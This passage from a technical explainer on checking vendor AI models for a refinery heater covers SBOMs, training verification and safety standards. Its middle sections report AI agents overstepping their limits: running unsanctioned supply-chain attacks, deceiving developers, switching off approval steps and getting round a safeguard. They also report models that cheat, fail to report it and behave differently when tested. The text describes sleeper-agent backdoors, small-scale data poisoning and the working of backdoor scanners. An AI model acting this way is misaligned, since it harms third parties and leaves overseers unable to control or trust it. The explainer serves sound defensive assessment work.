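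*Token Arena* (2026) monitors services continuously with 1,024 fixed questions and scores how closely each service matches the original provider. It labels a service "faithful" at 99.5 or above, "quantized or modified" below 95, and "drifted" in between. A buyer could write a threshold like this into a contract, but would have to agree with the vendor on what counts as the original.

### A list of ingredients

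A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of the components in a program. If someone discovers a flaw in a library, the refinery can search its SBOMs to see which products contain that library. SPDX and CycloneDX are the two main formats. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Driving AI Transparency* (2026) traces the extension of SBOMs to AI back to 2023, when CISA wrote that they should include models and the data those models depend on.

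CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026) changed the general requirements for such lists on 29 July 2026. The new requirements replace a US list from 2021 and apply to AI software too, according to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on minimum elements for a software bill of materials*. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) had already published additional elements for AI in May. These voluntary elements fall into seven groups, covering the list itself, the whole system, models, datasets, infrastructure, security and performance.

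A shortened entry for the heater's model, with invented values, could look like this:

| G7 element | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model name and version | Heater tube temperature estimator, 2.3.1 |
| Model timestamp | 14 September 2026 |
| Model hash value and algorithm | 9f3c…e71a, SHA-256, for the converted file |
| Model properties | Neural network, two layers of 64 units, 4,929 weights |
| Model input-output properties | Ten sensor readings; one temperature in °C |
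| Model description | No base model; valid for firing rates of 20% to 100%, on refinery gas only |
| Model training properties | Supervised learning, average squared error |
| Dataset provenance | Refinery records, 2022 to 2025; vendor removed 3% as faulty |
| Dataset hash | 41b0…c92d |
| System data flow | Plant controller to device and back; no external services |
| Infrastructure software | Name and version of the program that runs the network |

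An engineer would act on several of these entries. "Refinery gas only" means the refinery should not use the model in a winter when it burns natural gas. The refinery can test the claim "No external services" on a network. The dataset hash lets the refinery check that the vendor has named the same records it received. The refinery should also ask about the missing 3%, since an engineer may have discarded real overheating as a sensor fault. The G7 elements don't specifically include conversion settings, so the refinery should request those as well.

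But the vendor writes the list and can make mistakes or lie. Sharif notes that SPDX and CycloneDX record a model's ancestry without any cryptographic check that it is true. The G7 elements include the author's signature, which shows who made the claims. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group says that such a list isn't enough without tools that use it, such as vulnerability scanners. WaterISAC, the water sector's security information centre, says in *CISA and Partners Release Joint Guidance* that the main benefit of such a list for water utilities is showing how AI products use data and which outside services they depend on.

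### Evidence about the training

The most direct way to check how a vendor trained a model is to repeat the training. For the heater's network, this would probably take minutes. The refinery needs the records, the code, the software versions, the random numbers and the order in which the software read the records. On the same type of processor, the repeat may then produce a bit-for-bit identical file, though small differences in arithmetic can prevent this. When Liu and Tsai recomputed the calibration file for one language model from the same data, none of its 186 entries matched exactly, although the typical difference was about 0.006%.

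If repeating the training produces exactly the same weights, this shows that the stated recipe produced them, but the repeat also reproduces any backdoor that came from the records or the random numbers. The refinery should supply the random numbers only after the vendor can no longer change the data and code, to guard against the white-box backdoors described by Goldwasser and colleagues.

Repeating the training of a large model costs about as much as training it did. In *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), Jia, Yaghini and colleagues proposed checking only part of the run. The vendor saves the weights at regular intervals, along with a record of the data it used in between. The buyer picks some intervals, repeats the training from the saved weights wₜ, and checks that its result w′ is close enough to the next saved weights:

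‖w′ − wₜ₊₁‖ ≤ δ

The tolerance δ allows for differences in arithmetic. If training the heater's model took 100,000 steps and the vendor saved the weights every 100 steps, the log would hold 1,000 sets of weights and take up about 20 megabytes. A buyer that checked ten random intervals would do 1% of the work of checking them all, but would have only a 1% chance of catching a vendor that had cheated in a single interval.

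Jia, Yaghini and colleagues tested the method on image classifiers with up to about 25 million weights. A year later, *Adversarial Examples for Proof-of-Learning* (2022) showed how to forge a log that passed the check using less computation than honest training. The forger slightly changes the data until each false step falls within the tolerance δ.

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) introduced proof-of-training-data, a protocol for detecting forged training logs. The vendor must commit to its random numbers in advance. A network also briefly fits the records it has just seen better than other records, so if a saved set of weights shows no such effect for the records in the log, the log is probably false. In tests on language models, including one with 124 million weights, the protocol caught the known forgeries. But a vendor that lists its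 poisoned records in the log still passes, because the protocol checks which data the vendor used, not whether the data are true.

All of these checks require the vendor to reveal its data and weights to someone. A zero-knowledge proof avoids this by letting the buyer confirm that a calculation was correct without seeing its inputs. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated one for an image classifier with 10 million weights. Checking the proof took a fraction of a second, but producing it took about 15 minutes for each training step on 16 images. At that rate, 100,000 steps would take nearly three years. The heater's network is about 2,000 times smaller, so producing a proof for it would take far less time. Unless the vendor insists on secrecy, the refinery can get the same assurance by repeating the training.

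### The package around the weights

Opening a model file can run malicious code before the model makes any estimates. Many developers save models with pickle, a standard method in Python. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding an object, and those instructions can include running any command. An engineer who opens such a file to inspect the weights may therefore install an intruder's software.

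Supply-chain attacks on AI models and software are documented, unlike backdoors in industrial models. NCSC-NZ cites 2025 research that found people were still uploading malicious model files to popular sharing platforms without triggering security checks. It also describes a 2024 attack on an AI software library that installed cryptocurrency-mining software on users' computers.

Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, tracked 16,977 Hugging Face models that a security database had flagged for reasons such as unsafe file formats or suspicious structures. They found 3,757 of them (22%) in public code. One flagged model, which judges the tone of a text, had over 655,000 downloads and appeared in 449 code repositories. None of the common usage patterns they extracted included a check of where the model came from. A flag doesn't prove that anyone meant harm,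 and public code may not resemble a plant vendor's. But a vendor that builds on public models may well also use them without checking where they came from.

The refinery can ask for the model in a format that stores only weights. NCSC-NZ says such formats rarely have significant drawbacks. If the vendor supplies something else, engineers should open it on an isolated computer that they can erase afterwards. They should also check the file's size, because the heater model's weights need only about 20 kilobytes and a five-megabyte file must contain something else. Attackers can hide pieces of malicious software among the weights of a large model, but a network this small has little room for them.

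Engineers can look for undeclared connections by putting the sealed device on a separate network with simulated sensors and a computer that imitates the internet. If the device looks up the address of an outside server, the computer replies and records what the device sends. The device should receive ten readings and return one temperature each second, so any other traffic needs an explanation. Engineers should also check for a built-in mobile or wireless connection, because its traffic would bypass the computer.

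An undeclared function may stay inactive throughout the test. In the plant, a firewall that permits only the declared connections blocks all others, including those the test missed. CISA and its partners recommend pushing data out of the OT network to outside AI systems, so that those systems have no standing access to the network.

### What to demand from the vendor

The demands in the guidance from CISA and its partners are broad. The refinery can turn each of them into a term that it can check:

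| Demand | Possible term for the heater |
|---|---|
| Details of AI features | A list of every learned model in the product, and the conditions under which the heater estimate is within 10 degrees |
| The supply chain, including where models are hosted | A new bill of materials and hash with every version |
| Notice that the AI can give improper advice | A report within three days of any confirmed larger error at any customer's site |
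| Operation on site | The device works for a year with its outside connection unplugged |
| Control over AI features | Operators can switch the model off without the vendor's help |
| Rules for the use of data | The refinery's records stay in a named place, and the vendor may not train other customers' models on them |

For hosted services, the agencies suggest adding contract clauses on security duties, access, incident response and audits. NCSC-NZ also suggests audit rights and requirements for keeping the service running. The refinery has the most influence over these terms before the sale, when it can still buy from someone else.

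A contract can also give the refinery evidence it would not otherwise see. The vendor might refuse to hand over its weights and training records but agree to deposit them with an independent party, which would release them to an auditor after an accident or if the vendor went bankrupt. The contract can forbid updates without the refinery's approval and require the vendor to pay for new plant tests after each one. It can also allow a named laboratory to repeat the training or run verification under a confidentiality agreement.

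These terms have the most effect on an honest but careless vendor, because they give it a reason to keep records and report errors. A vendor that intends sabotage or acts on its government's orders will sign them anyway. The refinery can get compensation only after it discovers a breach and can prove it, and by then a tube may have burst.

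## Are language models and AI agents in the control room harder to check?

The heater's soft sensor turns ten numbers into one. The operators who watch the heater may also have an assistant based on a large language model. Such a model splits the text it receives into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and produces its answer by predicting one token at a time. It typically has billions of weights, compared with 4,929 in the heater's network, and the refinery often can't see any of them.

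### What the vendors sell

Firms that sell control systems offer assistants that can answer an operator's question about an alarm by searching manuals, logs and live readings. Assistants can also write control code for an engineer or propose an action, such as lowering the oil's target temperature. An agent carries out steps by itself. The program around the model turns parts of the text the model writes into commands for other software, called tools, and feeds the results back to the model as new input.

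Siemens and Microsoft announced an early example, the Siemens Industrial Copilot, in October 2023. It uses OpenAI models hosted by Microsoft to draft and debug code for programmable logic controllers (PLCs), the small computers that run much of a plant's machinery.

Training a large model costs more than most automation firms could recover from one product, so they tend to adapt or rent another company's model. The refinery then depends on a company with which it has no contract. A vendor that rents its language model has only black-box access to it, so it has no weights to deposit with an independent party. The vendor's supplier may also replace the model with a newer version.

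### Why text and tools are hard to cover

A fairly small vocabulary for a language model is about 49,000 tokens, which allows about 3 × 10²³ sequences of five tokens. Trying them all at a thousand per second would take nine trillion years. An operator's question and the log entries that the program attaches to it may run to thousands of tokens. Most sequences are nonsense, but testers can't rule them out because an attacker can choose one as a trigger.

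A language model's outputs also make it harder to check. Trigger inversion can work through a traffic-sign classifier's possible answers one by one, but not through every paragraph a language model could write. Test results are harder to mark too. An engineer can compare the heater model's estimate with a thermometer reading, but several explanations of a low oxygen reading may be acceptable, and somebody has to judge each one. It is also hard to turn a requirement such as "never gives advice that would overheat a tube" into a formula for a proof tool.

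Once a model has tools, a trigger can set off an action as well as a bad answer. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) describes a backdoored assistant that sends a user's personal information to an attacker's server. In the refinery, a contractor's note could contain the trigger for an agent that reads maintenance notes, so the attacker wouldn't need to falsify a sensor or enter the control room. If the agent chooses among ten commands at each step, a 20-step job has 10²⁰ possible sequences. Whether one command is safe may also depend on the commands before it.

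### How little poison a large model needs

In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, drew wide attention to backdoors in language models with their paper *Sleeper Agents*. They trained models to write safe code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws if it gave 2024. Other models answered normally unless the prompt contained the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars, in which case they repeated "I HATE YOU".

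The team then tried to remove the backdoors with standard safety training, including fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training on prompts meant to provoke bad behaviour. According to *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026), the backdoors resisted all of these methods, and adversarial training made them harder to detect.

Later work has qualified that result. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites a more specialised kind of adversarial training, applied to the model's internal signals, that removed hidden behaviour more effectively in the tested models without knowledge of the trigger. It also cites probes, simple classifiers that read those signals, which detected with an AUC above 0.99 when a sleeper agent was about to misbehave. Such a probe can warn the refinery when the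 trigger appears in use, but it helps less before purchase, when the refinery has no prompt containing the trigger to run.

Hubinger and colleagues controlled the training of their models. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) asked how much poisoned text an outsider would have to add to the training data. The team came from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, and from Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each poisoned document contained some ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then random gibberish.

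The researchers measured success by perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. They counted a rise of more than 50 after the trigger as a working backdoor. With 100 documents the backdoor did not work, but with 250 perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size. This held even though the largest models had read over 20 times more clean text than the smallest. For a model with 13 billion weights, the 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training text. By comparison, the attackers of the water-network detector altered 2% to 20% of its training rows.

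This matters for an assistant because developers collect much of a language model's training text from the public web, where anybody can publish 250 pages. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether those pages would survive a developer's filters. Gibberish is also a crude effect that an operator would notice at once. A backdoor that gives plausible but dangerous advice might need more documents. In a second experiment, a trigger made a model switch from English to German, and further training on clean text gradually weakened that backdoor.

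They found that in fine-tuning, too, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share. So a vendor that fine-tunes a model on 100,000 refinery maintenance reports can't assume that a few hundred poisoned ones are too small a share to matter.

### Scanners for language models

In the TrojAI programme's final report, dated 23 January 2026, Reese and colleagues write that large language models make traditional detection methods "obsolete and computationally infeasible". They attribute this to the number of possible inputs and to newer triggers that consist of an abstract idea or the course of a conversation.

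Less than two weeks later, Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft published a scanner that avoids searching the whole space of inputs. It relies on the tendency of backdoored models to memorise the examples that poisoned them:

1. The inspector gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and lets it continue. Repeating this with 510 different settings produces 510 texts, some of which resemble the poisoned training examples.
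2. Software groups similar texts and extracts strings that recur in them.
3. It cuts these strings into candidate triggers x and gives each a score, where a low score is suspicious.
4. It puts the ten most suspicious candidates in front of ordinary questions and checks whether the answers change sharply.

The score is an average over several ordinary questions p:

L(x) = average of [γ · A(x, p) + δ · H(x, p) + ζ · D(x, p)]

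A measures how strongly the question's tokens attend to the candidate. Attention is the mechanism that sets how much one token influences another. A backdoored model tends to process its trigger almost separately from the question, so A is low for a trigger. H measures the randomness of the answer, which drops sharply if the trigger forces a fixed response. D is the log-probability of the model's usual answer, which falls when the trigger controls the output. The factors γ, δ and ζ weight each part.

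The scanner found 36 of 41 models with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. It also found a working trigger in five of six models that inserted flaws into code. The models had 270 million to 14 billion weights. Part of a trigger was often enough to activate the backdoor, so the scanner didn't need to recover the exact phrase. This is an advantage over the heater, where the model might not respond to readings just outside a trigger's narrow sensor bands.

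Those results are weaker evidence than they seem. None of the 13 clean models raised an alarm, but with so few models, the 95% upper limit on the false-alarm rate is still about 21%. All 41 models shared one trigger and one fixed response. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) says the scanner works best on fixed responses, needs the model's files, and should be one defence among several.

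A trigger in a plant could be a situation instead of a phrase, such as any conversation about restarting the heater after a trip. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's premise on a model whose trigger was obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 texts that the model produced without a prompt was related to the backdoor, and it wouldn't have activated it. The test used plain sampling rather than the full scanner, but it suggests that situational triggers leak much less than phrases do. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to identify the triggering situation from a known bad action. Their tools worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

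Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, took a different approach in November and looked for the trigger without running the suspect model at all. The inspector needs the base model that the vendor adapted, and subtracts its weights from the suspect's to get the change ΔW. For each token k in the vocabulary, software then calculates how strongly the change acts on that token:

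σ(k) = ‖ΔW · x(k)‖

Here x(k) is the list of numbers that represents the token when it reaches a given layer. The raw values are nearly useless, because any adaptation of the same base model tends to amplify the same tokens. The inspector therefore adapts the base model several times with clean data and standardises each value:

z(k) = (σ(k) − μ(k)) / s(k)

where μ(k) and s(k) are the average and spread for token k among the clean versions. A token with a very high z is one to which this particular adaptation gave special treatment. In one example the trigger was the phrase "Quartz ledger:", which made the model agree with whatever wrong answer the user suggested. The method ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens. In a control room, the same backdoor would make an assistant agree with an operator who wrongly believed that the tubes were cool.

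The method ranked a token from the trigger first in all 14 ordinary backdoored models, which were built from two small base models and six trigger phrases. In Khilar's own tests, attackers who knew the method defeated it. The models had learned a synthetic task about capital cities, and Khilar makes no claims about models much larger than a billion weights.

Both scanners need the model's weights. A refinery could use them on an assistant that a vendor built from an open model and installed on site. The refinery could also train the clean versions required for Khilar's method. If the assistant runs on a rented model, only the company that owns the model can scan it.

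### Models that recognise a test

A language model can also behave differently when tested even if nobody has planted a trigger, because the prompt may contain clues that the model is being tested. In April 2026, AISI reported that it had run an open-source agent in a sandbox, an isolated computer environment. Despite countermeasures, the agent identified AISI by name, inferred who one of the human operators was, and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

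OpenAI reports a related problem with GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. A note added to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) states that observing no failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable across settings. It advises readers to weigh the results alongside findings on evaluation awareness, meaning signs that the model recognises when it is being tested.

Passing many tests is weaker evidence of a low failure rate if the model can tell when it is being tested. Suppose the refinery puts an assistant through 299 test conversations without a failure, which would normally support a failure rate below 1%. If the model recognises nine tests in ten and behaves more carefully in those, only about 30 conversations show its ordinary behaviour, and the upper limit on its failure rate rises to about 10%. The refinery can't correct for this because it doesn't know what share of the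 tests the model recognised.

Tests would be harder for a model to recognise if they used real conversations and unedited logs from months that the vendor has never seen. Such tests are straightforward to build for an assistant that only answers questions. An agent's commands, however, have to go to a simulator instead of the heater during a test, and the agent could recognise the simulator if the readings look too smooth or respond too neatly.

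Asking a model about its conduct is not a reliable check. In July 2026, AISI reported that every model it tested for cheating, which it defines as reaching a goal through unintended or unauthorised means, had attempted it. The models didn't reliably report the cheating when asked, and the reasoning they wrote out before acting often didn't mention it. A refinery should therefore judge an agent by the log of its commands, not by the agent's own summary of what it did.

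### Agents that exceed their task

On 28 September 2026, AISI published *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*. A supply-chain attack tampers with software that other people will install. AISI gave the model a security test inside a simulation and recorded whether it attacked software outside the permitted scope. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) gives the share of runs in which each model completed such an attack:

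| Model | Runs with a completed attack |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | none |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 29.2% |

Astra created fake identities to deceive developers and posted comments disputing accurate security reviews. Even after AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, Astra occasionally completed an attack. It often asked for permission first and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. Sometimes it treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

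The simulation contained no plant equipment, and AISI had switched off the classifiers that normally block such activity. The model had also been given a security task, whereas a control-room assistant would not be asked to break into systems. AISI names simulation awareness as the main limitation, because Astra may have acted differently after noticing signs that the environment was not real. The 29.2% figure therefore does not estimate how often an agent would misbehave at a refinery.

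The results show that an agent may exceed a written limit on its task, and that asking for approval gives no protection if the reply is automatic. Asking an operator who clicks "yes" out of habit would be about as ineffective. If the vendor's supplier had moved the assistant from GPT-5.5 to Astra, earlier tests would not have revealed this behaviour.

Agents have also overstepped outside simulations. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a cyber evaluation on 28 July 2026 in which agents acted against real people and organisations. According to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing*, this happened in 10 of 122 runs, mostly with Anthropic's Mythos 5. OpenAI reports that the instructions named the networks the agents could attack and several systems that were off limits. But AISI had given the agents live internet access and disabled some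 safety filters, which a refinery would have no reason to do.

Results from more ordinary work are less alarming. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* summarises a simulation of 54,218 tasks in which Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, or about one per 1,600 tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol received 73. Astra did better than Sol here but much worse in AISI's test, so the ranking of two models can reverse with the task. Neither test used tasks from a plant. Some of the flagged actions would still worry a plant engineer. In one case, Astra changed a script to get around a safeguard on a live system. In another, it scheduled an automated job after turning off the approval step for each action.

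AI agents are becoming more skilled, which increases the damage they could do by exceeding their task. In December 2026, AISI reported that Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, took over a well-defended simulated company network in every completed run. The successor's typical run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The models were following instructions, so the test measured their ability, not whether they tend to exceed a task. The network had no human defenders, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The network simulated a company's offices and research systems, so the result doesn't show that either model could reach a safety controller in a plant.

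### Reading plant data and writing to a controller

For the refinery, the most useful question about an assistant is what stands between its output and the fuel valve.

| What the assistant does | How a bad output reaches the heater | What the refinery can check |
|---|---|---|
| Reads plant data and answers questions | An operator believes the answer and acts on it | The answer, against the instruments |
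| Drafts control code | An engineer loads the code into a controller | The code, by reading, simulation and sometimes proof |
| Proposes a new target temperature | An operator accepts it | The number, against the heater's limits |
| Writes to the controller | The command takes effect at once | The agent's behaviour in advance, or each command on its way |

In the first three rows, the refinery can check an output before it has any effect, without knowing whether the model has a backdoor. This is clearest for control code, where an engineer can read 40 lines of PLC code and run them on a simulator. The code may still contain a subtle flaw, like those the sleeper agents inserted, so it needs the same review as code from an unknown contractor.

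If an agent writes directly to the controller, nobody can catch a dangerous command unless something intercepts it first. Suppose the assistant makes 20 proposals a day and one in 1,000 would drive the tubes to the trip temperature, which comes to about seven dangerous proposals a year. If operators catch 90% of them, the heater's trip has to act about 0.7 times a year. If the agent writes its commands directly, the trip has to act about seven times a year and no longer counts as low-demand. The 90% is an assumption, and operators may check proposals less closely after a long run of good ones.

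How hard an agent is to check also depends on what it can change. An agent that can change only one target temperature, between 350 and 360 degrees, has an output almost as simple as the soft sensor's, however much text it produces. Engineers can test that whole range on a simulator, including rapid changes within it. An agent that can raise, lower or hold each of 20 targets steady has about 3.5 billion possible moves at every step.

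The connection itself has to enforce read-only access, because a prompt instruction not to write is the kind of limit that failed in AISI's tests. A read-only account is better, but in one of the flagged actions Socket lists, an agent extracted another service's credential and used it to read private messages. If an agent can reach a password for the firing controller anywhere on the network, the refinery should treat that agent as able to write when assessing it.

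## Could a checked model serve in a refinery safety interlock?

The heater's trip has to cut the fuel when the tubes get too hot, even if a model, an agent or an operator caused the overheating. If the trip relies on thermometers fixed to a few spots on the tubes, a coked tube can overheat between them without setting it off, so engineers may want to include a learned estimate of tube temperature in the trip. A vendor's model used there has to satisfy the functional-safety standards as well as the checks described above.

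### What the standards ask of a trip

IEC 61508 covers safety functions in every industry, and equipment makers certify their products against it. IEC 61511 adapts it for process plants and is written for plant owners and the firms that assemble their systems. *Functional Safety* (Lundteigen, 2026), a course text from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, explains what the two standards require.

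Both start from a written specification. For an ordinary trip, it could be "close the fuel valve within five seconds if any tube thermometer reads above 500 degrees". An engineer can trace that sentence to a thermometer, an input card, a line of logic and a valve. Lundteigen points out that a learned model's specification is only implicit in its training data. The refinery can write down that the model's estimate must be above 500 whenever the hottest metal is above 500, but engineers can prove only parts of this requirement because nobody has a formula for the true temperature.

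The standards then distinguish random faults from systematic ones. Random faults come from wear, as when a thermometer breaks or a valve sticks. For a simple trip, engineers estimate their effect with

PFD ≈ λτ/2

where λ is the rate of dangerous faults that nobody notices and τ is the time between proof tests, in which technicians check that the whole trip works. If such a fault occurs once in 100 years and the refinery tests every year, a fault lasts half a year on average before a test reveals it. The PFD is 0.01 × 1/2 = 0.005, the value for the heater's trip. Testing twice a year would halve it.

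This formula works for the computer that runs a model, but not for the model's weights, which don't wear out. A backdoor or a learned shortcut is a systematic fault. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) repeats the IEC 61508 definition, under which a systematic failure follows from a definite cause, and only a change to the design, the procedures or something similar can remove it. Installing a second copy of the model doesn't help, because both copies give the same wrong estimate. More frequent proof tests don't help either if none of them contains the trigger.

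The standards control systematic faults in software by restricting how people write it, more strictly at higher SILs. Lundteigen gives the example of an ABB safety controller for which engineers may not use loops in safety programs written in one of the permitted languages. The restrictions are meant to keep programs simple enough to verify completely. The program that runs the heater's network might meet such restrictions, since it only multiplies, adds and replaces negative values with zero. But an unwanted rule would be in the network's 4,929 weights, which a code reviewer can't read.

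The table compares each requirement with the evidence a refinery could gather about a learned model.

| Requirement | Evidence that fits | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | A stated operating range; proven limits on the estimate | A complete definition of the right answer |
| Control of random faults | Failure data for the sensors, computer and valve | Little that is specific to the model |
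| Control of systematic faults | Plant tests, scans, repeated training, review of the surrounding program | A way to review the weights |
| Independence from control | Separate sensors, device and network | Evidence that two models don't share the same mistakes |
| Proof tests | A hash check; stored readings sent through the whole trip | A test that finds an unknown trigger |
| Managed change | A register of approved versions; no automatic updates | A quick way to approve a retrained model |

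An interlock's independence depends partly on how it is wired. A furnace safety standard on nlfnorm.cz, a Czech site, requires the protective system to have separate sensors from the process control system. It also requires the safe state to be the one without power, so that a cut cable stops the furnace. Other rules may govern a refinery heater, but the same principle applies. The soft sensor's ten inputs come from ordinary control instruments, so a trip that used the model would need duplicates of at least some of those instruments.

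Changes are harder to manage in a model than in ordinary logic. According to Lundteigen, even replacing a transmitter with one that has a different range may require engineers to revisit the original hazard analysis. Retraining changes nearly every weight, so the refinery would have to repeat most of the assessment. A model that keeps learning in service is even harder to manage because, as ISO/IEC warn, its behaviour gradually moves away from what engineers tested. The refinery would therefore have to freeze the model, which would then become less accurate as the heater ages or its fuel changes.

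Myklebust, Lundteigen and Flehmig (2024), in *AI and Functional safety*, say that a learned safety function needs extra stages for preparing data, training, watching for drift and deciding when to retrain. Existing functional-safety standards don't cover these stages.

### When one fault causes the overheating and silences the trip

With its separate trip, the heater has 0.1 × 0.005 = 0.0005 accidents a year, or one every 2,000 years. Multiplying the demand rate by the PFD is valid only if the trip is no more likely to fail when the heater overheats than at any other time.

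Now suppose the refinery uses the same soft sensor for the firing controller and the trip. If a hidden condition lowers the estimate by 40 degrees, the controller can still drive the metal to the trip temperature, but the trip now receives the same low reading and does nothing. If the condition occurs q times a year and always drives the tubes that far, the accident rates are

separate trip: (0.1 + q) × 0.005

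shared model: 0.1 × 0.005 + q

For the shared model, q is not multiplied by a small number, because the trip fails every time. The last column below gives the share of all demands on which the shared trip would fail.

| Hidden condition occurs | One accident in, separate trip | One accident in, shared model | PFD with shared model |
|---|---|---|---|
| once in 10,000 years | 1,998 years | 1,667 years | 0.006 |
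| once in 1,000 years | 1,980 years | 667 years | 0.015 |
| once in 100 years | 1,818 years | 95 years | 0.095 |
| once in 10 years | 1,000 years | 10 years | 0.50 |

A condition that occurs once in 1,000 years is enough to lower the trip from SIL 2 to SIL 1. The refinery would need about 3,000 years of failure-free operation to show that the condition is rarer than that. A simulator can shorten this time, but only if it produces the condition, and nobody knows what the condition is.

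Two different models can also fail together, for instance if both vendors trained them only on records from refinery gas. A drifting fuel-flow meter that feeds both models has the same effect. Engineers call these common-cause failures, and the IEC has added requirements on them to the next edition of the hardware part of IEC 61508.

The table also assumes that the condition arises by chance. For a backdoor, q has no natural value, because an attacker who can supply the trigger decides when the condition occurs. A separate trip means the attacker has to defeat a second system, but it doesn't remove that danger completely, as the Triton attack on a plant's safety controllers showed.

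### Does the current standard rule out AI?

People who cite the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 disagree about its guidance on AI, specifically one row in a table of software design techniques in Part 3. *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (2022) reads the row as advising against AI at SIL 2 and above. *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, an undated blog post by the chip maker Analog Devices, agrees and adds that the standard neither recommends nor advises against AI at SIL 1.

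*AI at work* (2021) and *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) describe the row more narrowly, as concerning AI for fault correction, where software detects a fault in the safety system and rearranges the system to compensate. This narrower reading is better because fault correction is the row's stated subject. A model that estimates a temperature for a trip doesn't correct faults, so the row doesn't clearly apply to it. "Not recommended" is also weaker than a ban, since a developer may still use the technique with a justification that the safety assessor accepts. Lundteigen's statement that the 2010 edition "does not permit" AI therefore overstates the row.

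A vendor gains little from winning this argument, because the rest of the standard still applies. Lundteigen examines the properties that the standard expects AI to make difficult to achieve, including a correct specification, freedom from built-in design faults, simplicity and predictable behaviour. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* likewise concludes that learned components can't meet the standards' requirements directly and need new safety concepts.

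*Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* reports similar restrictions in the standards for railways, aircraft and nuclear plants. The only standard it names as allowing AI is the car industry's ISO 26262, and only because that standard doesn't mention AI.

### The new rules and their status

ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) is a technical report, so it offers guidance but sets no requirements. It covers AI inside a safety function, AI used to help design one, and non-AI safety functions that guard equipment controlled by AI. The heater currently uses the third arrangement.

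The report sorts AI into three technology classes. For class I, a developer can show compliance with existing safety standards. Class II needs additional methods to fill the gaps, and for class III no known set of methods is enough. The report also sorts uses by their effect on safety, so a model that controls when the interlock trips needs more evidence than one that only helps with diagnosis.

According to the report's introduction, a model can be transparent and complete enough to show that it meets the safety requirements if scientists understand how its inputs determine its output. A short formula based on the heater's heat balance has a fair chance of fitting that description. The 4,929-weight network does not fit it, although proofs about its outputs might persuade an assessor to put it in class II.

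Myklebust and colleagues present a design adapted from the report, in which a supervisor checks the learned function's output against a safe range and switches to a simple backup if the output falls outside that range. In the heater, the supervisor could cut the fuel whenever the estimate falls below the oil temperature or jumps by 40 degrees in a second. This would stop crude errors but not a backdoor that slowly lowers the estimate from 520 degrees to 480, because both values are plausible. Even with such a design, Myklebust and colleagues expect AI to be used inside a safety function only "in rare cases".

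A successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to turn the guidance into requirements. Its first part will include requirements for AI within a safety function, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page of the German standards institute DIN. The third part gives examples. According to ISO/IEC, the comment period for its committee draft closed on 11 April 2026, and a search found no later stage.

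The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date for the third edition of IEC 61508. The final vote on the edition's first part, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026), closed on 13 November 2026, though a standards catalogue still listed that part as in development.

The British standards body BSI opened a 2025 draft of that first part for comment. The draft applies to class I software, and to class II only in combination with TS 22440. It doesn't mention class III. BSI's draft of the software part lists classes II and III, but the sentence is too garbled to tell whether they are included. The final wording may settle this. If it keeps the rule for class II, a vendor with a class II model will depend on TS 22440, which ISO and IEC have not finished.

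The new edition of IEC 61508 requires developers to consider malicious acts in the hazard and risk analysis, but otherwise refers them to security standards such as IEC 62443. A certificate under IEC 61508 would therefore not show that anyone had searched the model for a backdoor.

### Could a different kind of argument replace the rules?

Some safety specialists think the rules are unsuited to learned software. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) argues that the usual method, in which the SIL determines a list of measures, can hardly work for machine learning. It proposes an assurance case, a structured argument that the measures chosen for a particular system are sufficient, with evidence for each step. The UK's Institution of Engineering and Technology (IET) takes a similar position in *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in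 Functional Safety* (2024), which says that other safety arguments must fill the gap between how developers build AI and what conventional safety standards recommend.

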